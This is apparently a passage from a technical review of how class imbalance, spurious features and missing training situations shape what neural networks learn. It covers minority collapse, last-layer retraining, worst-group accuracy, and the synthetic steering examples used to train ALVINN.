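The exact formulas require small starting weights, very small training steps, squared error and inputs whose correlations have a suitable structure. The proof that the constant component is strongest also depends on the two similarity conditions, which real images meet only approximately. A linear network cannot represent many of the distinctions a practical network learns later in training, so the theory is most useful for the early stages.

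Saxe and colleagues compared their formulas with a non-linear network on one task with 32 uncorrelated inputs. The learning curves were similar, but the researchers expected the match to depend on the problem. Rubruck and colleagues also made only qualitative comparisons. These results support the claim about the order in which networks learn, but the nine-to-one delay in the example is not a prediction for an image classifier with a 9:1 imbalance.

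### The preference of an untrained network

A network can favour one class before training. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) passed CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs through small convolutional networks with random weights. Some networks used tanh units, whose outputs can be positive or negative, and average pooling, which averages the activities in each small region. These networks usually assigned about half the photographs to each class. Others used ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest activity in each region. These usually assigned nearly all the photographs to one class.

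The preference arises because the average activities of ReLU units are above zero. Each logit multiplies these averages by its own random weights, which gives each class a random constant that does not depend on the input. The network predicts the class with the larger constant unless an input's particular features outweigh the difference. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random inputs, the theory implies that in half of all random initializations, the network assigns more than about 68% of inputs to one class.

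Max pooling and inputs that are not centred on zero can also create the preference. Extra layers only amplify an existing preference. Shifting the ReLU outputs so that they average zero can remove the preference.

If two classes are equally common and a network assigns 90% of inputs to one of them, its accuracy cannot exceed 60%, so training must remove the preference. In *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) found that this took longer when the preference was stronger, and that the resulting gap between the classes resembled the effect of class imbalance even though the data were balanced. They also studied normalisation layers, which rescale the activities inside a network. Networks made nearly even first guesses when these layers came after the activation function, but often did not when the layers came before it.

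Early accuracy on each class is not enough to show that class frequencies caused a skew, because a network's random initial weights can also make it favour one class. Repeating the training from several random starts helps to separate the two causes. A skew caused by class frequencies should keep favouring the majority class, whereas one caused by the initial weights should favour different classes from one start to the next. On imbalanced data, the initial preference can add to the majority's advantage or offset it.

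### Returning to the average on unfamiliar inputs

A trained network still stores the average answer, mainly in its biases, and this answer can dominate again when an input activates few of the features the network has learned. Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, using convolutional networks and a transformer. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy or blurred photographs, sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries.

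They measured two things for each test set:

1. To measure how unfamiliar the inputs were, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test set from the training set. Its average probability that a test input came from the test set was the score, with 0.5 for indistinguishable sets and 1 for perfect separation.
2. To measure how close the outputs were to the optimal constant solution, they averaged the difference between each output and that constant.

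As the first score rose, the outputs generally moved closer to the constant. This happened with cross-entropy, squared error and a loss for networks that predict both a number and its uncertainty. On unfamiliar inputs, the uncertainty predicted by these last networks rose towards the overall spread of the training targets, so the pattern was not just outputs shrinking towards zero.

Training adapts each hidden layer's weights to a limited set of activity patterns. Unfamiliar inputs produce patterns that match the weights less well, so the signal weakens as it passes through the later layers and the biases make up more of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the activity entering one of the final layers to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They found the same weakening with and without normalisation layers.

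The evidence that networks return to unequal class frequencies is less direct. In a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10, each class makes up 10% of the data, so returning to the class frequencies looks the same as becoming equally unsure about every class. The theoretical argument for a two-class network also has a gap. It shows that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore reflects the class frequencies only if these examples have a similar mix of classes to the full training set. If five are positive and five are negative, the bias is zero even when the training set has a 99:1 imbalance.

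The unfamiliarity score can be high even if a test set is only a narrow selection of familiar inputs. In the experiment on Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks are often less confident about inputs they misclassify, so this selection may itself have brought the outputs closer to the constant.

Kang and colleagues also found two clear exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to cause errors, the digits scored as more unfamiliar but produced stronger activity in the hidden layers and moved the outputs further from the constant. The second exception was in networks that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the average, but scattered noise pushed them higher. The researchers suggest that the networks may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles,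 but did not establish this.

Other research has found that networks can give extreme outputs on inputs far from their training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the two findings hold under different conditions, and that a return to the average is more likely with many input dimensions, normalisation layers or softmax outputs. Softmax alone is a weak safeguard, because it keeps each probability between 0 and 1 but still allows the network to be almost certain of a wrong class. The paper also argues that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than an extreme output, because people are less likely to question it. For example, a network trained on scans with 1% positives might return to its average on images from an unfamiliar scanner. It would then report a low probability of disease for sick and healthy patients alike, which would look normal.

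Kang and colleagues showed that the choice of training target can make the default answer safer. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network that returns to these averages will decline to answer, since 0 is the highest predicted reward.

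On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. Standard classifiers never abstained, because every training label named a class. The two kinds of network earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting networks outperformed the classifiers by a growing margin as the images became less familiar.

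## What imbalance does to features, the last layer and test accuracy

After the early drop, a large network's minority recall can recover to 100% on the training set while the network still misclassifies many new minority examples. These errors may come from the features (the activations of the last hidden layer) or from the last layer, which turns those features into logits.

### Perfect recall in training, lower recall on new examples

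Mustapha and colleagues trained networks on 30 two-class datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.87 to 129.44. By the end of training, the networks classified nearly every training example of both classes correctly. On test examples, recall was generally lower for the minority class than for the majority class, and the gap tended to be smaller at lower ratios. Networks trained on three balanced pairs of iris species had a test recall of 100% on every class except one, where it was 90%.

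The dataset with clearly separated classes, which the networks had learned at the same speed, was again an exception. Its minority class has only about 22 examples, but the network recognised both classes well on the test set. (The paper's text gives this dataset a ratio of 110:1, while its table gives 100:1.)

This is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Mustapha and colleagues split each dataset only once, into 80% for training and 20% for testing. In 17 of the 30 datasets, the minority class has 42 examples or fewer, which leaves about eight or fewer for testing. The smallest minority class has seven examples, so its recall depends on one or two test examples.

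Low test recall also doesn't prove that a network failed to learn. In the blood-test example with 1% positives, the best possible classifier finds only one positive in ten, and the classes overlap heavily in many of these datasets. The gap between training and test recall is better evidence. A network that gave correct probabilities would miss about the same share of positives in both sets, so perfect training recall on overlapping classes suggests the network memorised individual examples. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks overfitted their representations of the minority class, but they did not measure the features directly.

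### Why training features differ from new ones

Ten examples with 100 features each are usually linearly independent, so even a single layer of weights can fit any labels for them. A perfect fit to ten minority examples is therefore weak evidence that the network has found what they have in common.

For example, suppose the true averages of two classes are 4 units apart, and each of the 100 features varies around its class average with a variance of 1. The training set has 10 minority and 1,000 majority examples. A classifier computes each class's average from the training set and assigns every example to the class with the nearer average. It ignores the class priors, so they cannot cause its errors.

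| Example | Average squared distance to the minority average | Average squared distance to the majority average |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, from the training set | 90 | 116 |
| Minority, new | 110 | 116 |
| Majority, new | 126 | 100 |

Random variation in the 100 features adds 100 to each squared distance. The average of the ten minority examples also has an error, with a squared size of about 100/10 = 10, compared with only 0.1 for the majority class. This error puts the minority average further from new examples but closer to the ten examples that produced it, so training examples look much more typical of their class than new ones do.

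The classifier gets about 99% of the minority training examples right but only 72% of new minority examples. The next table shows how this depends on the size of both classes.

| Minority and majority training examples | New minority examples recognised | New majority examples recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 and 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 and 1,000 | 72% | 99% |

Having only 10 minority examples lowers accuracy by 8 points even when the classes are balanced. Increasing the majority class to 1,000 examples lowers it by another 18 points, because the minority average is then much less accurate than the majority average, and new minority examples often end up closer to the majority average.

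Mustapha and colleagues list two explanations from earlier research for deep networks' poor test performance on minority classes. Some researchers found that training features deviate from test features, and more so for smaller classes. Others argue that the decision boundary lies too close to the minority's features. In this example, the error in the minority average causes both problems.

### One weight vector per class

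*Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023) divides a network into a feature extractor, which includes every layer except the last, and a classifier, which is the last layer. The classifier has one weight vector and one bias for each class. If h is the list of features for an input, the logit for class k is

w_k · h + b_k = |w_k| |h| cos θ + b_k

where |w_k| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. A class gets a high logit when the features point in the direction of its weight vector. When they do, a longer weight vector raises the logit further.

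Suppose two classes have weight vectors at right angles and no biases, and the majority's vector is twice as long as the minority's. A feature vector between the two gives equal logits when it is 63 degrees from the majority's vector. The majority class therefore gets 63 of the 90 degrees between the weight vectors, leaving 27 for the minority class. If the weight vectors were equally long, each class would get 45.

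Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, observed that in networks trained on long-tailed sets of photographs, classes with more training images tended to have longer weight vectors.

### Neural collapse in balanced training

When classes are balanced, the last layer tends towards a symmetrical arrangement that Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. It appears when training continues long after the network has fitted every training example. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, describe four properties:

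- The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average.
- Measured from the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible.
- Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its class average.
- The network assigns every input to the class whose average is nearest.

With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

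### Minority collapse

To study the imbalanced case, Fang and colleagues replaced everything below the last layer with the assumption that training can set each example's features freely. Training in this model adjusts the features and weight vectors together to minimise the average cross-entropy, with one limit on the average squared length of the weight vectors and another on that of the features. These limits stand in for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

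Fang and colleagues solved the model numerically for ten classes, some with many examples each and the rest with few. As the imbalance ratio rose, the angle between the minority classes' weight vectors shrank until, at a finite ratio, it reached zero and the vectors became identical. They call this minority collapse.

After collapse, all minority classes have the same logit for any given input, so the network cannot distinguish between them. This happens because of the limits on the length of the weight vectors. Two minority classes can have different logits only if their weight vectors differ, and the part of each vector that creates the difference counts towards the limit. If minority examples make up a small enough share of the loss, using that length to separate majority classes lowers the loss more than using it to separate minority classes.

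The threshold depends on the number of classes and the limits, and tighter limits lower it. Fang and colleagues found the finite threshold by calculation, but proved only that the minority vectors converge as the ratio goes to infinity.

They then trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The angles between minority weight vectors again fell to zero, and they did so at a lower ratio when weight decay was stronger. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the model's threshold closely matched the observed one, although the researchers had set the model's two limits using the trained networks' weights and features.

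Some of the ratios were extreme. With seven majority classes, ResNet-18 collapsed at 3,000:1 on FashionMNIST, which left two images per minority class, and at 5,000:1 on CIFAR-10, which left one. A collapsed network also misclassifies some of its training examples, but this barely lowers its training accuracy because the minority classes are so small. With seven classes of 5,000 images and three classes of 5 images, the minority classes make up 0.04% of the data.

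In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues separated the effect of more majority data from that of less minority data. They kept the same 6 FashionMNIST images in each minority class and raised the number in each majority class from 6 to 6,000. Accuracy on the minority classes fell. The table gives the results at 1,000:1, with the last column calculated from the overall accuracy.

| Network | Majority and minority classes | Accuracy on minority classes | Accuracy on majority classes |
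|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 3 and 7 | 15.3% | 98.0% |
| VGG11 | 5 and 5 | 20.3% | 94.9% |
| VGG11 | 7 and 3 | 17.0% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 and 7 | 30.7% | 98.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 and 5 | 34.3% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 7 and 3 | 5.5% | 92.1% |

Minority collapse cannot explain all of these errors. If a network confused three minority classes only with one another, it would still get a third of their images right. The accuracies of 5.5% and 17.0% show that the networks also assigned many minority images to majority classes. Some of this bias toward majority classes is a correct use of the class frequencies in the training data, which differ from those in the balanced test set.

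### The last layer when every training example is fitted

Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, also let training choose the features freely, but they required the model to classify every training example correctly, with the logit of the correct class at least 1 above every other logit. The solution is the set of features and weight vectors that meets this requirement with the smallest total squared length.

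In the solution, the logits do not depend on class size. With k classes, every training example has a logit of 1 − 1/k for its own class and −1/k for each of the others. For four classes, these are 0.75 and −0.25. The features of each class still converge to a single point, as in neural collapse.

Imbalance changes the weight vectors and features that produce these logits. If half the classes are minority classes and R is the imbalance ratio, the squared length of a majority weight vector divided by that of a minority one is

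[(1 − 2/k)√R + s/k] / [(1 − 2/k) + s/k], where s = √((R + 1)/2)

The cosine of the angle between two minority weight vectors simplifies to (s − 2)/(k − 2 + s). The table gives the results for ten classes, five of them minority classes.

| Imbalance ratio | Length of majority vectors relative to minority vectors | Angle between two minority vectors | Angle between two majority vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
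| 1:1 | 1.0 | 96° | 96° |
| 10:1 | 1.6 | 88° | 98° |
| 100:1 | 2.4 | 70° | 99° |
| 1,000:1 | 3.0 | 48° | 99° |

At 100:1, minority features are about 2.9 times as long as majority features, which makes up for the shorter minority weight vectors. Minority weight vectors also no longer point the same way as their own class's features. At 100:1, the angle between them is about 36 degrees, compared with 6 degrees for a majority class.

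In this account, minority vectors become identical only as the ratio approaches infinity. A network that fits every training example cannot have identical weight vectors for two classes, so minority collapse requires training errors. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that collapse does not occur at any finite ratio if the penalty on length is small enough, whereas Fang and colleagues argue that reducing weight decay does not remove the problem, because a higher ratio can still cause collapse. The disagreement may come partly from the loss, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues sum over examples and Fang and colleagues average. In an average, each minority example counts for less as the majority grows, so the same penalty becomes stronger relative to the minority's loss.

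Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested their predictions on ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks at ratios up to 100:1. On MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the last layer moved closer to the predicted arrangement than to the symmetrical one. The match was better for weight vectors than for features, and better for lengths than for angles. At 100:1 the networks approached the prediction more slowly. These results are compatible with the other experiments, because ResNet-18 collapsed there at much higher ratios.

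With only two classes, the theory predicts the symmetrical arrangement at every imbalance ratio. If it holds for Mustapha and colleagues' two-class datasets, unequal weight vectors cannot explain the low minority recall there. The theory also describes only training examples, all of which have equally good logits, and does not predict where the features of a new example will fall.

### Retraining only the last layer

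Kang, Xie and colleagues tested how much of the poor performance on rare classes comes from the last layer. They trained on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have 5 to 1,280 images each, and tested on a balanced set. They trained a 50-layer ResNeXt network for 90 epochs in the ordinary way, drawing every image equally often. Then they froze the features, reset the last layer to random weights and trained it for 10 epochs, drawing every class equally often. For comparison, they also retrained larger parts of the network.

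| Training | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Then retrain the last layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Then retrain the last block and last layer | 61.4% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Then retrain the whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| Draw classes equally often from the start | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |

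Retraining the last layer more than tripled accuracy on the rarest classes. The features did not change, so they already held information about those classes that the original last layer had not used. Sampling classes equally often from the start was less effective, and changing the features in the second stage made results worse.

Kang, Xie and colleagues reached nearly the same overall accuracy, 49.4%, even without retraining. They divided each weight vector by its own length raised to a power between 0 and 1, which made the vectors more similar in length. They also dropped the biases, which had a negligible effect on the predictions. Biases can in theory encode the class priors, but in these networks the lengths of the weight vectors mattered much more.

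Part of the gain from 7.7% to 27.0% comes from correcting for prior shift rather than from repairing a fault in training. The prior shift arises because the training set is long-tailed and the test set is balanced.

### How much performance falls

Mazurowski and colleagues studied imbalance in medical diagnosis in *Training neural network classifiers for medical decision making* (2008). They used simulated data with few examples and many correlated features, then checked their conclusions on real breast cancer diagnosis data. Even modest imbalance reduced performance. Backpropagation generally did better than particle swarm optimisation, a method that searches for good weights with many candidate solutions at once, especially with few examples and many features. Repeating minority examples had no clear advantage over leaving the data unchanged.

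A decade later, Buda and colleagues measured the effect of imbalance in convolutional networks, on tasks of increasing difficulty. With balanced data, their networks had an error rate below 1% on MNIST digits and 9.75% on CIFAR-10. In one test on the digits, they made class sizes fall in even steps from 5,000 images to one. ROC AUC hardly changed, perhaps because most classes still had hundreds or thousands of images. When the minority classes were all equally small, performance fell more when there were more of them.

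ImageNet showed a large drop, though only when most classes were small. Majority classes had 1,000 images each.

| Minority classes out of 1,000 | Imbalance ratio | Share of the full training set | Average ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:1 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 10:1 | 91% | 99.4% |
| 800 | 50:1 | 22% | 96.3% |
| 900 | 100:1 | 11% | 90.1–90.7% |

A score of 99.5% means the network ranks 1 in 200 pairs of images wrongly, and a score of 90% means it ranks 1 in 10 wrongly. The last training set was also only about a ninth the size of the full one, so the drop comes from both imbalance and having less data.

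### Whether the features suffer too

Kang, Xie and colleagues suggest that imbalance might not be an issue for learning good features, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that drawing rare classes more often did not improve the features. All the features they compared came from the same long-tailed images, so they did not test whether balanced data of the same total size would have produced better ones.

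*Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) cites another study that also found that rebalancing during ordinary training harms the features, and that natural sampling harms the last layer's performance on rare classes. It cites later work that found a mismatch between the features and a last layer trained separately.

Buda and colleagues' ImageNet results also suggest that extra majority images help the features. For the case with 900 minority classes, they trained other networks on only 10 images from every class, which removed the imbalance. Average ROC AUC was 84% to 88%, which was 2.4 to 6.4 points lower than with 1,000 images in each of the 100 majority classes. Better results on those 100 classes can't account for the whole difference, because raising their ROC AUC from about the average to 100% would have added less than 2 points to the overall average. Results varied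 by more than 4 points between runs, but the direction was the same in all three.

This is compatible with the fall in minority accuracy that Fang and colleagues found when they added majority images, because ROC AUC, unlike accuracy, does not depend on which class has the highest logit. More majority data can improve the features while making the network choose majority classes more often.

Other evidence suggests that imbalance still harms the features of rare classes. After Kang, Xie and colleagues retrained the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 61.5% for the most common classes and 27.0% for the rarest. Some of this gap may come from the last layer, which was trained on fewer than 20 images of each rare class. But in Ye and colleagues' four-class experiment, slower learning on the majority classes raised test accuracy, which fits the view that ordinary training also distorts minority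 features. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) recommends self-supervised pretraining, which learns features without class labels, as one way to improve minority features.

Pretraining on other data does not by itself protect the last layer from class imbalance. Kang, Xie and colleagues pretrained a 152-layer ResNet on the full ImageNet collection, then trained it further on Places-LT, a long-tailed set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

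| Last layer | Classes with over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the features | 45.7% | 27.3% | 8.2% |
| Retrained with classes drawn equally often | 42.0% | 37.6% | 24.9% |
| Lengths of weight vectors adjusted | 37.8% | 40.7% | 31.8% |

Despite the pretraining, accuracy on the rarest classes was 8.2% before correction, close to the 7.7% on ImageNet-LT without pretraining. Adjusting the weight vectors reduced the accuracy gap between the most common and rarest classes from 37.5 to 6 points, so the features could distinguish many rare scenes. On iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed collection of 8,142 species, a 50-layer ResNet with the same adjustment was about 69% accurate on common, medium and rare species alike. Equal accuracy does not prove that the features were equally good, because rare species may be easier to tell apart,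 and the adjustment itself lowers accuracy on common classes while raising it on rare ones.

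## Rare or missing combinations of inputs and outputs

Even when every class has the same number of examples, some combinations of a class and another feature can be rare. For example, a training set might contain 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels, with most of the animals standing on their usual background.

| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Camels | 5 | 95 | 100 |
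| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The imbalance ratio is 1 between the classes and 1 between the backgrounds, but 19 between the largest and smallest groups, which are the combinations of animal and background. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 190 of the 200 photographs right, or 95%. Its recall is 95% for each class, so its balanced accuracy is also 95% and does not reveal the problem. But the rule gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, is 0%.

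The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A network that labels every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel would be right half the time if all four combinations of animal and background were equally common in use. It would always be wrong if every cow stood on sand and every camel on grass.

Using the background can be correct. If shape and background are independent within each class, grass adds ln(95/5), or about 2.9, to the log-odds of "cow", just as a class prior of 95% would. Suppose a blurred animal on grass has a shape that is ten times as common among camels as among cows. The odds are then 19 to 10 in favour of a cow, a probability of 66%, which is correct as long as the frequencies stay the same. If the shape alone identifies the animal, however, the background should make no difference. Networks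 also misclassify rare groups in tasks where shape is sufficient, and class frequencies cannot explain those errors.

### Why a network uses the background when the shape is enough

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which the shape always determines the label, a straight boundary can separate the classes by shape, and the background is sometimes misleading. Linear classifiers still relied on the background, for two reasons the paper calls geometric skew and statistical skew. Earlier explanations had assumed either that the shape was only partly informative or that the background was easier to learn, and neither is true in these tasks.

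Geometric skew concerns the solution that training eventually approaches. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly turns the weights towards the max-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Examples close to the boundary require a longer vector.

Nagarajan and colleagues found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the required length grows with the number of training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more hard cases, but they do not prove it. If so, the 95 cows on grass would include some with ambiguous shapes, while the five on sand might all be easy to recognise.

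For example, suppose shape evidence is positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background counts as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The hardest cow to classify on grass has shape evidence of 1, and the hardest on sand has 3. For the hardest camels, the values are −1 on sand and −3 on grass.

| Weights on shape and background | Score of hardest cow on grass | Score of hardest cow on sand | Squared length of weights |
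|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both classifiers fit the training data, but the one that uses the background has a smaller weight norm, so it is the max-margin classifier. For a new cow on sand with shape evidence of 0.8, it computes a score of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1 and misclassifies the cow as a camel. The classifier that uses only shape would classify it correctly.

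In the informal version of their theorem, Nagarajan and colleagues bound the weight on the background between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. Here r is the length of the shape-only weight vector needed to fit the minority groups, divided by the length of the one needed to fit all the data. If r is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. At a weight of 0.6, changing the background moves an example's score by 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 into −0.2. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11.

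Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose that every animal has shape evidence of exactly +1 or −1, so there are no hard cases. The max-margin classifier then gives the background no weight. But in the first training step, each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its input and the target. That product is 1 for the shape and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background, so the classifier first relies on both almost equally. Later gradients could correct this, but they shrink as the classifier fits the examples.

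Nagarajan and colleagues analyse an exponential loss, e to the power of minus the score on the correct side, which behaves much like cross-entropy here. If the weights start at zero, the steps are very small and p is the share of examples with the usual background, the weights after training time t are

shape weight = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

background weight = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

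The table gives their values for p = 0.95.

| Training time | Shape weight | Background weight | Background as a share of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 11% |

The background weight levels off at ½ ln 19, half the log-odds that an animal on grass is a cow. Its relative influence falls only because the shape weight keeps growing, though ever more slowly. At time 100, the classifier would still misclassify a new cow on sand if its shape evidence were less than 37% of the usual amount. With groups of equal size, the background weight would stay at zero.

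To isolate this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched its label and one with a feature that did not. They then repeated the matching copies until there were ten for every non-matching copy. Repetition adds no new examples, so it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the spurious feature, both on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added. This agrees with Buda and colleagues' finding that a class's share of the data has an effect of its own.

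The proofs cover only linear classifiers on these simple tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues stress that no single mechanism explains every failure. In one experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of label. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The tint did not predict the label, but they found a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

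### Accuracy on the rarest groups

The Waterbirds dataset has the same structure as the cows and camels example, but its rarest group is much smaller. Sagawa and colleagues also tested ordinary training on two other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

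| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Smallest group in training | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Words such as "never" | 1,521 of 206,175 (implication with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

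Training accuracy was at least 99.9% on every group in all three datasets, so the low test accuracies come from a failure to generalise, as with the minority classes in Mustapha and colleagues' datasets. This failure has little effect on average accuracy. On Waterbirds, a 40% error rate on a group that makes up about 1% of the data lowers the average by only about half a point.

Ordinary training did even worse on the rare groups when it could not fit all the training data. With a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 35.7% on the training set and 21.3% on the test set. When Sagawa and colleagues instead stopped training after a few epochs, these accuracies were 7.1% and 6.7%. Average test accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. As with a rare class, the errors were concentrated in the rare groups, where they added least to the total loss.

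Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that networks trained to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays had learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat it. The networks performed poorly on patients who had not yet been treated, for whom a diagnosis matters most (cited in Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*).

### Why a larger network could do worse

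In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested how error changes as models grow past the size needed to fit every training example. They reweighted the training loss, dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that every group counted equally. Larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst-performing group.

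| Dataset | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group training error, same model | Worst-group test error, models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | 12.4% | over 60% at the largest sizes |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 17.7% | 42.4% at best |

A small model cannot memorise the rare examples. If it relied on the background, it would get them wrong, and reweighting increases the loss from those errors, so it has to use the bird. A large model can fit every example in more than one way. It can use the background for the common groups and memorise the rare ones, or it can use the bird and memorise the examples in which the bird is unclear. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation.

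The simulation had 3,000 examples, of which 10% belonged to the minority groups, so a model that relied on the spurious feature would have to memorise about 300 examples. The core feature, which represents the bird, consisted of 100 noisy numbers. Their average was centred on 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. It therefore had the wrong sign in about 16% of cases, and a model that relied on the core feature would have to memorise more examples, at least 476. If the groups were equal in size, relying on the spurious feature would require memorising 1,500 examples, more than relying on the core feature would.

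The simulation results fit this account. With 10% minority examples, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal or replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, the largest models did best. They also prove, for a simplified linear model with a majority-to-minority ratio of at least 2,000:1, that a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. The proof assumes that the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues note that real networks may rely on a spurious feature for other reasons, such as its simplicity.

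Larger models had higher worst-group error only when training was reweighted. Without reweighting, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds for both small and large models. Each Waterbirds model had only one trained layer, on top of random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, so the experiment could not show whether a larger network would have learned better features.

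Pham and colleagues trained whole networks of different depths and widths in the ordinary way, without group labels. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group in any experiment. Larger pretrained networks did consistently better on that group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made little difference on CelebA. Extra size did not help networks that started from random weights. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than size alone, perhaps because a larger pretrained network already has features that separate a bird from its background.

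*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for pretrained networks that receive further training. Larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy with suitable pretraining and balanced classes, but could have worse accuracy otherwise. These results don't show that increasing model size solves the problem. Pham and colleagues found that a method that uses group labels in training generally did better on the worst group than ordinary training.

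### Situations that a good driver never demonstrates

In the Waterbirds dataset, the rarest combination appears 56 times. When a network learns to act by copying a person, some combinations may never appear, because a skilled person avoids the situations that would produce them.

ALVINN was a network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Its input was a 30 by 32 pixel camera image. Five hidden units connected the image to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Backpropagation trained the network to output a human driver's steering direction for each image.

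Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, identifies two gaps in the data that this produces:

- A good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the images never show the van off-centre with the steering needed to bring it back. A small error by the network could take the van into a position for which it had no training.
- Long straight stretches produce many similar images with the same answer. The network would forget what it had learned about curves and steer straight ahead everywhere.

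A network trained to drive tends to steer straight ahead because straight driving is so frequent in its training data, much like a classifier that always predicts the majority class. But reweighting the existing images could not make up for missing recovery situations, because none of the images show them.

Pomerleau filled the gap in the training data with artificial examples. The program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to show the road as it would look from a van up to 1.75 metres off-centre. For each shifted image, it also corrected the steering direction to bring the van back to the point ahead that the driver had been steering towards. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another version of the system, which also rotated the images by up to six degrees.

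To prevent forgetting, the program kept a buffer of 200 examples and trained on all of them in every cycle. Each cycle added the original image and its 14 shifted copies, then removed 15 old examples:

1. It removed the ten examples with the lowest error, which were mostly common situations that the network had already learned.
2. It removed five more at random. Without this step, examples in which the driver had briefly steered the wrong way would have accumulated, because their errors stayed high.

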